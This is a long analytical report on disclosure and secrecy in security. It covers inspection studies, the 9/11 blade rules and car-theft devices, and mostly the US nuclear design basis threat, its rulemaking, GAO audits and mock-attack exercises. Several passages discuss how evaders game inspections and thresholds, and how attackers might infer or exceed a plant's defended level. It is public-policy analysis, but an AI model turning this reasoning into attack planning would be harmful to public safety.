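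Unpredictable inspections cut the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points relative to markets without inspections, while predictable ones cut it by 6 points, a drop that could be due to chance. The difference between the two was statistically significant (*p* = 0.036). To get past inspections, some vendors who kept selling hid hake in coolers behind the stall, and others put it on ice and claimed to have bought it before the ban. By the end of the month, nearly 70 percent of the stalls still selling hake in the inspected circuits were hiding or freezing it.

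More frequent inspections may have taught vendors these tricks sooner. Weekly visits reduced sales by 16 points and twice-weekly visits by 7, but the difference was not significant. The news also seems to have spread. About 4 percent of vendors in uninspected markets within ten kilometers of an inspected one hid or froze their hake, while none did farther away.

Both trials compared a pattern that people could learn with one they could not, rather than a published schedule with a secret one. People learned the regular pattern within weeks, although nobody had announced it. Keeping a schedule secret gives little protection if inspectors always come on the same day of the week. The drivers and vendors learned quickly because they faced the same decision every few days and a mistake cost them only money.

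### A published calendar and a published threshold

To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites measure particulate air pollution only once every six days, and it publishes each year's dates in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 and found 1.6 percent less particulate pollution around these sites on measuring days than on other days. The difference disappeared when a site stopped measuring altogether, and there was none around sites that measured every day. Since few other things follow a six-day cycle, the published schedule is the likely cause.

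The gap rose above 7 percent when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and almost vanished when its air had been good. People used the schedule mainly when their county was in danger of breaking the limit, since a county that does so faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal highway money. On measuring days, cities were also 10 percent more likely to issue public warnings asking residents to pollute less. This suggests that local governments played some part, though Zou could not show exactly who cut pollution.

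Some local authorities may have gone further. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors whose shutdowns looked strategic.

Zou's results are better evidence about how defenders prepare for a test than about how terrorists prepare for a raid, because counties are not attackers. They are closer to the operator of a nuclear plant who knows the date of a force-on-force exercise, a mock attack that tests the guards.

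Cash reporting has a published threshold but no schedule. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Some customers split larger sums to stay below that figure, a federal crime called structuring. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court described a gambler who owed a Reno casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. After learning that the casino would have to report the cash, he went from bank to bank in a limousine the casino lent him, buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each.

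Banks must also report transactions below the $10,000 threshold if they look suspicious, and they may not tell the customer. A customer who knows the threshold therefore can't be sure that a $9,000 deposit will pass unnoticed. Prosecutions prove that people split deposits to avoid a known threshold, but they can't show how many do it without getting caught.

### The knives of September 11

The evidence that the September 11 hijackers chose weapons to fit just under a published limit is weaker than it first appears.

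The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned "deadly or dangerous" articles from aircraft cabins. According to the final report of the 9/11 Commission (2004), its rules did not expressly prohibit knives with blades under four inches, and the airlines' guide for checkpoint staff explicitly permitted them. The FAA did not consider such knives menacing, and most local laws allowed people to carry them. Finding them would have required much more sensitive metal detectors, so the limit depended partly on what checkpoints could detect. The four-inch limit dated from 1972, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA's exception for knives puzzling to some*. The airlines' guide barred box cutters, but an FAA spokeswoman said this was the industry's requirement, not the government's, CBS News reported.

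At a hearing in January 2004, the staff of the 9/11 Commission said that hijackers had bought at least two Leatherman knives, folding tools with a locking blade of about four inches. Investigators had not found these knives among the belongings the hijackers left behind. The staff's best working hypothesis was that several hijackers had carried utility or pocket knives that the rules allowed.

The hijackers' reasons are harder to establish. The 9/11 Commission's staff concluded that they "counted on beating a weak system," as quoted in Government Executive's *Panel highlights FAA failures before terrorist attacks* (2004). All 19 had passed through the checkpoints, and they had certainly planned with care. The commission's *Staff Statement No. 4* says they chose early flights on large aircraft carrying enough fuel to cross the country. However, the commission's final report also includes an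 account from Ramzi Binalshibh, a conspirator whom the United States later captured. According to Binalshibh, the hijackers' leader, Mohamed Atta, told him that Atta and two of the other pilots had carried box cutters on earlier flights without any trouble.

If that account is true, the hijackers had tested the checkpoints with an item that the airlines' guide prohibited. They would then have relied on what screeners let through in practice at least as much as on the written rule. They may also have known about the four-inch limit, or wanted knives that were easy to conceal. None of this shows that they chose knives because the blades were within the limit.

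The limit also applied to what passengers could carry, not to the level of attack the aircraft was defended against. Short knives were enough partly because airlines trained their crews to cooperate with hijackers and land safely. That training was based on the assumption that hijackers wanted to negotiate and live. Banning three-inch blades would have made the plot harder but would not have corrected that assumption.

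### Protection that thieves can and cannot see

Car thieves have faced both hidden and visible versions of the same defense. Lojack is a radio transmitter that helps police find a stolen car, and nothing on the outside of the car shows it is there. Fitting one therefore makes every car in the area a little riskier to steal, but does not make that particular car less likely to be stolen.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply in places where Lojack became available. Other crimes changed little, which makes a general decline in crime a less likely explanation. They estimated that buyers received less than a tenth of the device's total benefit. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, the rate of car theft fell by 50 percent in Boston and 35 percent in Newark after Lojack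 arrived, though these before-and-after figures may include the effects of other changes.

Thieves in both countries could know that Lojack existed and what it did, but only those in Mexico could tell which cars had it, because Ford fitted it to a publicly known set of models in some states. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) found that thefts of those models fell but that owners of other cars were worse off.

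The owner of a protected car would like thieves to know it is protected, as the model by Cremonini and Nizovtsev predicts for a well-protected computer system, but the other owners on the street are better off if thieves don't know. A regulator responsible for many sites may therefore reasonably forbid owners to advertise protection that would send attackers to a neighbor.

Visible house alarms raise the same problem. In *Alarming Behavior*, Coll found that they divert a measurable amount of burglary to homes without alarms, but concluded that they probably still do more good than harm. The evidence on policing is mixed. *Hot Spots & Place-Based Policing*, a summary by the governance research network EGAP, includes a study from Colombia in which extra patrols pushed crime into the surrounding areas. But Banerjee and colleagues cite other studies in which crime also fell near the patrolled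 places, and one in Bogotá where property crime seemed to move but violent crime mostly did not.

How readily attackers switch targets depends on what they want. A thief who plans to sell a car's parts can use almost any car, so he can easily leave a protected one alone. A group that wants material for a nuclear weapon has far fewer targets. Showing the group a strong defense at one site may divert it to another site with the same material or make it give up.

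### Exceeding a limit instead of staying under it

The ratings of safes and vehicle barriers come closer to a published defended level. The door of a safe with the American rating TL-30 withstood skilled testers using common tools for thirty minutes of working time. A barrier rated M50 can stop a 15,000-pound truck at 50 miles an hour. A burglar who looks up the rating can bring a cutting torch, which the TL-30 test does not cover, and a bomber can look for a heavier truck.

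The studies of testers, drivers and fish sellers can't show whether real attackers plan around a defense's known limits, because nobody in them had to decide how much force to bring against such a defense. Records of burglaries would be better evidence. If burglars plan around the ratings, those who attack thirty-minute safes should tend to come with more time or stronger tools than the test allowed for. If they don't, many should give up or get caught before they open the door.

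Until such evidence exists, the studies of thresholds and schedules show only that some people notice a limit and adjust to it when enough is at stake, even if nobody has told them where it is. They are a poor guide to how many attackers would act on knowing what level of attack a defense can withstand, because staying under a limit is usually much easier than exceeding one. A man with $27,000 in cash can make three deposits of $9,000 with two extra trips to the bank, and a drunk driver can take another road, without accomplices, weapons or training.

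Each person recruited to help overpower a guard force may reveal the plot. If each member has a 5 percent chance of doing so and the guards can stop eight attackers, a team of nine has about a 63 percent chance of reaching the day of the attack undiscovered. The size of the guard force deters most people before they ask for an exact number. But the exact number could be valuable to a group already willing to attack. If the group had to allow for guards who could stop as many as twenty attackers, it would need 21 people, and its chance of staying undiscovered would fall to about 34 percent.

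A defended level is also harder to learn from experience than an inspection schedule. Chilean vendors could discover the inspectors' habits by selling fish and occasionally paying a fine, so publishing the schedule would have added little to what they could soon learn themselves. Attackers learn much less from attacking a guarded plant, as the discussion of Swire's model showed, so an armed group could learn far more if the plant published the number of attackers its guards can stop.

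Some kinds of force are easy to add, though. If a building is empty all weekend, a burglar can break into a safe rated for thirty minutes by working for an hour, whether or not he has read the rating. The owner gains little by hiding the rating and would do better to install an alarm that brings the police within twenty minutes.

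## The nuclear design basis threat, public in outline and secret in detail

Unlike the rating of a safe, the number of attackers a US nuclear plant must stop is available only to people with special authorization. The rest of the description of the attackers is public and fills about a page of the federal regulations, in section 73.1 of title 10 (10 CFR 73.1). It contains two design basis threats (DBTs). One concerns radiological sabotage, an attack intended to release radiation, and covers power reactors and the fuel factories that hold large amounts of weapons-usable uranium or plutonium. The other concerns the theft of that material and covers only the factories.

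### The public text

Both DBTs describe a force that can attack as one group through a single entry point, several groups through several entry points, a mix of groups and individuals, or individuals entering separately. A plant must prepare for all four. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained when it adopted this wording in 2007 that a plan able to stop one large group but not several small ones would break the rule. The reverse would also break it. The attackers may also use stealth or a diversion, so guards who all respond to the first explosion may be going to the wrong place.

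The attackers have military training and are "willing to kill or be killed." They know which equipment or places they need to reach. They carry automatic weapons with silencers and long-range accuracy, explosives for breaking in or destroying the reactor, and incapacitating agents. The guards have gas masks to protect them from these agents. The attackers may also have help from an employee, who might only pass them information, or might open a gate, switch off alarms and join the attack. The rule lists an "internal threat" separately, without describing it further.

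The attackers can use land and water vehicles to get close to the most important parts of a plant, and they may set off a truck or boat bomb during an armed assault. The last item is "a cyber attack," which the Commission explained as the ability to exploit a site's computers to change data, lock out users or stop equipment that the computers control. The rule doesn't specify the number of attackers or accomplices, the weight of explosives or the hackers' level of skill.

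### The withheld documents

The quantities are in the adversary characteristics documents (ACDs), one for each DBT. A separate technical document explains the choices, which are based largely on intelligence, and two regulatory guides describe how operators should apply them. None of these documents is public.

Some of this material is classified, and the rest is Safeguards Information (SGI), which is unclassified but which US law still withholds from the public. To read either, a person needs authorization and a need to know. The guide to the sabotage DBT contains SGI, and the guide to the theft DBT is classified. The public wording of the two DBTs is almost identical. The Commission acknowledged in 2007 that the ACDs and guides differ, but it classifies the differences, so a reader of the rule can't tell whether a factory holding bomb material must stop a stronger force than a power reactor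 must.

When the Commission proposed the current rule in 2005, it argued that each further detail it published would raise the chance of attackers exploiting it. It also accepted that the public had a "vital stake" in the plants' security and needed enough information to comment. As a compromise, it published only an outline. The 2005 notice gives no example of attackers using such a detail and no estimate of how much a published number would help them, so the compromise rests on the agency's judgment.

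The International Atomic Energy Agency advises protecting any DBT that operators use, and a state could follow this advice without publishing even an outline. The United States publishes an outline because its DBT is a regulation, and an agency must normally publish proposed changes to a regulation and invite comments.

### From "several persons" to no number

The rule used to give quantities in vague terms. From 1979 it described sabotage by "several persons," but the wording had changed considerably by the time the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the final rule in March 2007.

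| Feature | Before 2007 | Since 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a sabotage force | "Several persons" | Not stated |
| Size of a theft force | "A small group" that could form two or more teams | Not stated |
| Weapons | "Up to and including" hand-held automatic weapons | "Including" hand-held automatic weapons |
| Help from inside | May include "a knowledgeable individual" | Knowledgeable inside assistance, number not stated |
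| Transport for saboteurs | A four-wheel-drive land vehicle | Land and water vehicles |
| Vehicle bombs | A four-wheel-drive vehicle, for sabotage only | Land and water vehicles, for sabotage and theft |
| Cyber attack | Not mentioned | Included |

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Commission consulted intelligence agencies, state and local governments and the industry, and on April 29, 2003, it ordered existing plants to prepare for a stronger attacker. It kept the details of that attacker secret but disclosed the kinds of improvement that followed: more guards and patrols, extra barriers, vehicle checks farther from the buildings and stricter screening of workers. The public regulation stayed the same for almost four more years. During that time it described a weaker attacker than the one plants had to stop, and only people with access to the orders knew how much weaker.

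In July 2004, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a nuclear watchdog group, petitioned the Commission to change the public text of the DBT and base it on the abilities of the September 11 attackers, with a margin of safety. It also wanted plants to build "beamhenges," shields of steel beams and cables that would stop an airliner before it reached the reactor. The Commission received 845 comments, 528 of them form letters. Nine state attorneys general and about 20 public interest groups commented. Most comments supported the petition or asked for a stronger DBT, but every industry comment opposed the petition.

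In August 2005, Congress gave the Commission twelve factors to consider. Several became part of the rule, including coordinated groups, suicidal attackers, inside help, attacks by water and cyber attacks. The Commission left out attacks from the air. It also left out long fires because it regarded a fire as the result of an attack, not a trait of an attacker. It pointed out that the law required it only to consider the factors.

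The 2007 rule describes a more dangerous attacker than the old one but reveals less about how strong an attack guards must be able to stop. The old rule covered weapons "up to and including" automatic weapons, so readers knew that guards did not have to prepare for anything heavier. The new rule says only "including", which sets a minimum without stating a maximum. The old phrase "a knowledgeable individual" also suggested one accomplice, while the new wording allows for any number. The Commission said that it wanted this flexibility, and that "several persons" and "small group" were too subjective to make the rule clearer. It can now raise the number of attackers in the ACDs without changing the public text, or lower it if the remaining force could still attack in all four ways.

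### What people could comment on

The proposed rule drew 919 comments, from about 903 individuals, 13 citizen groups, a county, a utility and two industry groups. About 820 of the comments asked for beamhenges or similar shields against aircraft. Others addressed the number of attackers, the amount of explosives and the types of weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission cited these as proof that nobody needed the secret details to take part in the rulemaking.

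Comments on the kinds of attack did affect the text. The proposal had described attackers operating "as one or more teams." Some commenters warned that a plant might read the "or" as a choice, prepare for one team and ignore three. They cited a 2005 decision in which a licensing board had noticed the same ambiguity. The Commission rewrote the sentence to require a defense against each mode of attack, though it did not concede the point. It also added cyber attack after a commenter asked for it, although Congress had already raised the subject and earlier orders had required plants to deal with it.

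Outsiders could not tell what effect comments on the number of attackers had. Several people wanted plants to prepare for 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11. The Commission replied that the US government had counted those attacks in two ways. One official report described four separate hijackings, which would make the largest group five, while the FBI described a single act by four coordinated teams. The Commission had considered both views in a statistical study of hundreds of terrorist attacks, including a few unusually large ones. It had compared the results with the few known attacks on guarded sites and with terrorists' own training manuals. It did not say which count it had preferred or what number it reached.

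Other commenters asked for protection against as many as two dozen attackers in several groups. The Commission said it partly agreed and referred them to the new wording on modes of attack. They could not tell from this whether the secret number was eight, which would have made their complaint urgent, or thirty, which would have made it unnecessary. The Commission was right that people could comment without the details, but these commenters could not find out whether they disagreed with it about the size of the force.

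### Drafts for the industry and two states

Before the first deadline for comments, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave the draft ACDs and guides, which contained the details, to the states of New Jersey and Illinois. It also gave them to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, at the Institute's request. Critics objected that the industry could now influence the rule in private, and that the Commission was turning secret orders into a regulation to avoid public scrutiny.

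The Commission answered that the institute had clearance and needed the documents to help plants plan their defenses. It said the two states had also obtained clearance and shown a need to know, but that other interested parties did not necessarily have such a need. It also said it had neither received nor considered any non-public comments on the rule, and had published all the comments it did consider. If accurate, this answers the charge of private lobbying over the rule. But the industry still had an advantage in the public debate, because the institute, unlike the citizen groups, could compare the proposed wording with the secret numbers before it wrote its comments.

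The Commission also had to explain why the ACDs, which set the number of attackers, were not part of the rule. It answered that they are guidance, which describes how a plant can comply but is not legally enforceable. US law lets agencies issue and revise guidance without inviting public comment. In practice, a plant must satisfy inspectors, so it has little choice but to plan for the number of attackers in the ACDs. The legal status of the ACDs later became an issue in court.

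The industry disliked this arrangement too. Its representatives wanted the Commission to make the ACDs and guides part of the rule, so that it would have to consult the plants before changing them. The Commission refused, partly because including the documents in the rule might have exposed them to public disclosure, but it agreed to record its reasons whenever a new threat led it to change the documents. This gives some protection against arbitrary changes, though the public may never see the reasons.

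### What private guards can be expected to stop

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave two reasons for limiting the DBT to what private guards can reasonably be expected to stop. The first is legal, since guards at nuclear plants generally carry only weapons that civilians may own, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to defeat an attacker whom only military weapons could stop. The second is a division of labor that goes back to 1967, when the agency's predecessor, concerned about Cuban attacks on reactors in Florida, ruled that plants need not defend themselves against enemies of the United States.

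The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) charged in 2006 that this standard measures the guards' abilities rather than the threat. The Commission's own account partly supports the charge. It noted that guards might get better weapons in the future and that it could then raise the DBT, which would not require terrorists to become any stronger. The Commission responded by pointing to its intelligence assessments and saying that guards would keep fighting a stronger force, though less effectively. It declined to draw a fixed line between a plant's responsibility and the government's.

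Critics suspected that the real limit was cost. The law does not let the Commission consider cost when it decides what protection is adequate, as a federal appeals court stated in 1987 in a case brought by the Union of Concerned Scientists. The Commission insisted that it had not done so in the rule, but said that the ACDs and guides could take into account the relative costs of different ways to meet the requirements. Cost may therefore influence the secret details, though not the public outline, and outsiders can't check how much it does. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the industry's influence on those details.

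Some commenters reasoned that if private guards could not stop an attack, the government should take over plant security. The Commission replied that it had no power to order this and did not want it. It estimated that a federal force would need more than 7,000 new employees and might cost over $1 billion a year. A federal force would also leave each plant with two chains of command in an emergency.

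The standard does not require nuclear plants to stop a hijacked airliner. The Commission wrote that this would take missiles, which belong to the military, and that someone would have to identify the plane as hostile and get permission to fire within minutes, with people living nearby. It relied instead on airport and airline security to prevent such an attack and on emergency measures at the plants to limit the damage. It considered these measures sufficient and so rejected beamhenges, the proposed steel shields around plants. Its engineering studies of a limited number of plants found a low likelihood that an airliner would both damage the reactor core and release enough radiation to affect public health.

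The Commission had stated publicly that guards do not have to stop an aircraft. This gave attackers little useful information, since nobody would expect guards with rifles to shoot down an airliner. But it allowed hundreds of people to object, and the Commission had to explain itself at length. The public could not challenge the size of the truck bomb in the same way, because it was secret.

### What an attacker could work out anyway

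Critics of the secrecy have also argued that attackers could infer the level from public documents. The old wording made this fairly easy. Under the theft DBT, "a small group" had to be able to form at least two teams, which means at least four people if a team has at least two members. The sabotage DBT specified only "several persons" and did not mention teams, so a reader might have guessed three or four. The reader would also have known that plants did not have to prepare for anything heavier than automatic weapons, and would have had reason to think they prepared for only one accomplice.

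The current wording reveals less. Several groups of at least two people still make at least four attackers, but the text suggests no upper limit. Other public facts narrow the range somewhat. The regulations require at least ten armed responders at each power reactor, and the private-guard standard implies that the specified attackers are not too strong for a force of roughly that kind. An attacker could also use what he sees from the road. He would still be guessing, and in the earlier example of an attacker who pays for each unit of force, the highest level he thought possible made an attack too expensive.

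The argument from inference was therefore stronger before 2007, and it is awkward for both sides. If attackers can work out the number, secrecy protects little and mainly keeps the public from judging the number. If they can't, critics who call it too low can't know it either, unless someone has told them. Attackers are better placed to work it out, though, because a serious attacker may watch a plant for months or befriend a former guard, and few people who live nearby will do either.

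### The proposal of June 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its security rules to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks. The Commission published its proposal in June 2026. Its chairman, Ho K. Nieh, complained that the existing rules had "reflected the threats and technologies of the past" (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, 2026). Yet the proposed text does not change the description of the attackers in § 73.1 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026).

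It would change what plants must do about those attackers. Their security programs would have to give "reasonable assurance" of protection instead of the current "high assurance," although the Commission decided in 2016 that the two phrases mean the same in practice. The minimum of ten armed responders would disappear, and each plant would work out how many it needs. Plants could also rely on the police for some or all of their armed response, which is the change the Union of Concerned Scientists objected to. A plant would need the Commission's approval to rely entirely on outside help. Tactical drills would fall from four a year to two. Each guard would take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year, although each plant would still hold at least one a year.

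Some sites would no longer have to meet the DBT, or would have to do much less to defend against it. Operators that store spent fuel in a separate secured area could choose lighter rules that do not include the DBT. A reactor would be exempt from most of the physical protection rule if its operator could show that the specified attackers could not release radiation above set limits, even if no guard or operator tried to stop them. That analysis depends on the attackers' explosives and equipment, which are in the ACDs, so people living near an exempt reactor could not check it, even though they could read the radiation limit.

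The Commission also wants to loosen the handling of Safeguards Information (SGI). Plants must now generally process it on computers with no connection to an open network, and they may discuss it by voice only over Commission-approved technology. Under the proposal, they could use commercial encryption that meets a federal standard. They could also view documents over a network, provided the server stayed in a locked security container and the system prevented copies from reaching other machines. The rules on who may read SGI would stay the same. The Commission argued that the present rules treat SGI too much like classified information, even though it is unclassified and the DBT concerns attackers who do not work for a state. The burden falls heavily on companies designing new reactors, which need the threat information early.

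In other respects the proposal would make less information public. It would remove many specific requirements for barriers, searches and access control from the regulations and keep them only as voluntary guidance. The Commission issued fifteen draft guides with the proposal and withheld two because they contain SGI. One covers physical protection programs at power reactors, so some requirements that anyone can read today may become advice that only cleared readers can see. The Commission said that most changes to the two guides merely bring them into line with the new rule, and that the public could comment without seeing them. It gave much the same answer about the ACDs in 2007.

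In July 2026 the Commission released a record of its closed meeting on the DBT, but neither the record's title nor the proposal shows whether the secret numbers are changing. Comments on the proposal were originally due by July 27. On July 17 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission released *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), and it appears not to have issued a final rule by early December.

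## Audits and mock attacks under secret specifications

Most people have to rely on someone with clearance to judge whether the secret numbers are high enough. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined them after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) strengthened the design basis threat (DBT) in April 2003. Christopher Shays, who chaired a House subcommittee on national security, had asked how the agency decided what attacker plants must withstand, what plants had done in response and how well the NRC tested them.

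GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) is the public version of a report whose classified version adds details of the DBT. The auditors compared the old DBT, the draft of January 2003, the staff's final recommendation and the version the commissioners approved, which no outsider could have done. They also interviewed three of the four commissioners who had made the decision. But they did not see everything, because the NRC had blacked out passages that came from other agencies, and one of those agencies refused to release its text.

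### How the threat changed between drafts

The NRC's threat staff began with intelligence reports on what terrorists had done around the world. They dropped capabilities more typical of a foreign army, then asked who had used the remaining ones, how often and against what kind of target. They also considered whether an attack had taken place in a stable country or in a civil war, because attackers in the United States would find it harder to organize and stay hidden.

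The number of attackers the NRC staff chose falls within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They rejected a higher number because a larger cell is more likely to be caught before it strikes, and they reasoned that several cells like those of September 11 would not necessarily attack the same plant. The auditors disclosed part of this reasoning but not the number. The reasoning narrows the range a little, and people who later asked the NRC to prepare for 19 attackers could have inferred from it that the staff probably disagreed.

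In January 2003 the staff sent the draft to other federal agencies, state authorities and the industry. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected to several items on the industry's behalf.

| Item | The institute's objection | Staff's final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | Improbable, likely to be detected, and some sites lack the land to keep it far enough away | Reduced to the size the institute had proposed | Accepted the reduced size |
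| Weapons | One would make existing bullet-resistant shields obsolete; another would cost $1 million to $7 million per site to defend against | Removed several | Removed two more |
| Violent insider | $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment, and $5 million a year for staff | Kept | Kept, but let plants reduce the likelihood by screening and monitoring employees |

The commissioners also reduced the weight of equipment that each attacker could carry.

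GAO called the process "generally logical and well defined," but concluded that it created the appearance that the NRC had made changes to suit the industry. The staff had adopted changes the industry wanted even though the intelligence had not changed. The head of the threat staff denied making changes solely because of industry views. The staff may have chosen a smaller bomb because terrorists had rarely used one as large as the draft proposed. The auditors could show that the staff's final figure matched the institute's, but they could not show why.

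The commissioners' removal of the two weapons is harder to explain as a judgment about the intelligence. The staff had reported that one had turned up in weapons caches inside the United States and the other in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners gave no reason for removing them in the memorandum recording the decision. In their written votes, one commissioner said that such weapons belonged to an enemy of the United States, which plants need not defend against, and another asked whether private guards could reasonably cope with them. A third, who wanted both weapons in the DBT, told the auditors that he supported including one of them because plants could afford to defend against it. The NRC said in 2007 that cost had not set the level in its rule, but at least some commissioners had clearly considered cost in 2003.

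GAO recommended that an office other than the threat staff collect the industry's comments, and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for what private guards can reasonably be expected to stop. The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed. It replied that it had consulted the industry during the threat analysis only to save time after September 11, and had since gone back to consulting it afterward. It rejected any suggestion that its decisions were arbitrary and said that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners' judgment. GAO later recorded that the NRC had assigned another branch to do the first evaluation of comments from the industry and others.

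In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian called the public report "shocking" and said it detailed the industry's inappropriate influence. This went further than the auditors, who had found an opportunity for influence and the appearance of it. Readers without clearance could not examine the drafts to decide whether Brian or the NRC was closer to the truth.

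### A stricter specification for government sites

The auditors could also compare the NRC's attacker with another secret one. The Department of Energy, which owns the US nuclear weapons plants and laboratories, writes its own DBTs. Its officials told GAO that they had used intelligence similar to the NRC's to set the number of attackers. But the department's DBT for radiological sabotage included weapons that the NRC's did not, and nuclear plants would have needed substantial extra protection to stop attackers who carried them. The NRC's staff had considered some of these weapons but removed them during drafting.

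The department set an even higher level for sites that hold nuclear weapons or the material for them. The NRC argued against comparing this level with the one for power plants, because a stolen bomb could do far more harm and thieves must fight their way out as well as in. The objection is fair, but it does not explain why the NRC was also generally less demanding about sabotage, even though its staff had cited a long-standing commitment to work with the department toward comparable protection for comparable facilities.

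A demanding specification protects a site only once the site meets it. Power plants had to meet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new design basis threat (DBT) by October 2004, while the Department of Energy gave its own sites until October 2006 to comply fully with its DBT for sabotage. In a separate 2005 report, GAO urged one of the department's offices to take prompt, coordinated action to meet the new threat.

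### How a mock attack works

GAO warned in 2004 that NRC officials were generally approving plants' new security plans without visiting the sites. NRC was relying largely on force-on-force exercises to test the plans, and it would need three years to hold the exercises at every plant.

As of 2025, an exercise began with inspectors walking around the site, studying the guards' positions and testing attacks on a model of the plant. They then wrote scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. The scenarios were carried out by a mock attack team, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security Report for 2012* identifies as the Composite Adversary Force. The attackers and guards fired lasers instead of bullets, while a second shift of guards kept protecting the plant.

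The attackers try to reach a "target set," the smallest group of components whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. They may not bring more people, explosives or weapons than the DBT allows. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, gives four possible results:

- effective: the guards carried out the site's approved defensive plan successfully;
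- marginal: the attackers destroyed part of a target set, but not all of it;
- ineffective: the plant failed to show that it could carry out its plan effectively;
- indeterminate: something distorted the exercise so badly that inspectors could not judge it.

Guards can stop every attacker and still not receive an "effective" result. For example, inspectors may call the exercise indeterminate if the guards win by improvising in a way that conflicts with their training.

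The NRC publishes the totals for each year but puts the details of individual results in a nonpublic enclosure. The 2024 figures come from its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program*, and the 2023 figures come from its report for that year.

| Year | Exercises held | Effective | Indeterminate | Marginal | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 35 | 33 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 38 | 34 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
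| 2025 | 33 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Over the three years, 3 of 106 exercises were ineffective, or about 3 percent, and another 6 were marginal or indeterminate. No year from 2018 to 2025 had more than two ineffective exercises. The NRC gave each of them a "Green" finding, the mildest grade, which means very low security significance. A plant can receive this grade after losing a mock attack, provided it corrects the problem.

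The NRC began regular exercises in 1991, and some early ones went badly. *U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants* (Los Angeles Times, 1998) reports that, according to the program's director, David Orrik, the attackers at one reactor reached and simulated sabotaging enough equipment to melt the core. The NRC had just canceled the program. A week after the article appeared, the agency announced that it would bring the program back (NRC, 1998). Eleven sites were still untested.

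Failures from that decade can't serve as a baseline for today's 3 percent. GAO found in 2003 that plants had used more guards in the exercises than on a normal day, that the attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and that participants carried rubber guns. The NRC responded that the report "misrepresents" the current level of security, pointing to improvements since September 11. Since then, the specified attackers have become stronger, plants have added guards and barriers, and exercises have used lasers instead of guesswork to determine who shot whom. Better guards could lower the failure rate and stronger attackers could raise it, but an outsider can't adjust for the attackers' strength because it is secret in both periods.

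### What a pass rate leaves out

Suppose a plant's guards would stop nine attackers 60 percent of the time and six attackers 95 percent of the time. If the regulator lowered the specified number of attackers from nine to six, the expected pass rate would rise to 95 percent without any improvement in the guards. The public could see the reason if the specification were published, but if it were secret, they would see only that the plant had apparently become much safer. Secrecy makes honest exercises especially important, because their results are among the few figures outsiders get, but it also makes those results hard to interpret.

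Each plant's sample is also small. A plant that would lose one attack in five has a 64 percent chance of winning two exercises in a row, and it may not face the NRC's attackers again for three years.

The guards, unlike the public, know the specification. At one inspection that GAO watched, attackers entered the protected area in all three exercises and appeared to reach their targets in two, though problems with the exercise left the outcomes uncertain. In those two, guards left their bullet-resistant posts outside and moved indoors once they had accounted for as many attackers as the DBT specifies. Those posts had covered a hole the attackers had made in the perimeter, so if a real team had one more member, that person could have entered through it.

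The defenders here had learned the number of attackers and planned as though no more could come, much like Lazear's students who study only for the test. Advocates of secrecy worry instead that attackers will learn the number and bring one more person. The NRC required a second inspection, which the plant passed after its owner spent $37 million on improvements in the six months between the two.

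Guards may also learn about a particular attack beforehand. During a safety check before one exercise, an employee made gestures that may have shown guards that evening's targets. In another inspection, guards could watch the attackers take up their starting positions. Attacks also tended to begin soon after the agreed period opened, so guards could guess when they would start.

In June 2003, guards at the Department of Energy's weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, repelled four simulated attacks, although computer models had predicted that they would not. The department found that contractor employees had been tipped off about the attacks, OODA Loop (2004) reported, and a wider investigation uncovered cheating over two decades. Guards had put up barricades before tests and departed from their real response plan to improve their results. Investigators caught them partly because the results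 looked too good.

A 2008 test at another of the department's sites, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, produced a more believable result. Commandos who normally guard other nuclear facilities attacked the laboratory, starting inside the outer fences. According to The Washington Times (2008), a spokesman called the initial results "disappointing" and said such tests were held to find weaknesses.

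### The overhaul of April 2026

The NRC will soon stop running its own exercises. Until January 2026, it ran two at each plant every three years. It then cut this to one and began to observe more closely another that the plant runs itself. NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), which the staff sent to the commissioners in February, proposed returning to two NRC exercises, held during a single visit, and dropping the observed one. The staff argued that a single exercise may end quickly or test only one line of attack.

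The commissioners refused in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), dated April 2, and kept the single NRC exercise for the current cycle, which ends in 2028. After that, the agency will observe one exercise conducted by the plant instead of running its own, a step the staff had not recommended. The staff must present a plan for the change by June 2028. The commissioners also told the staff to consult people outside the agency during the transition about problems that could arise when the NRC stops providing laser equipment and mock attackers.

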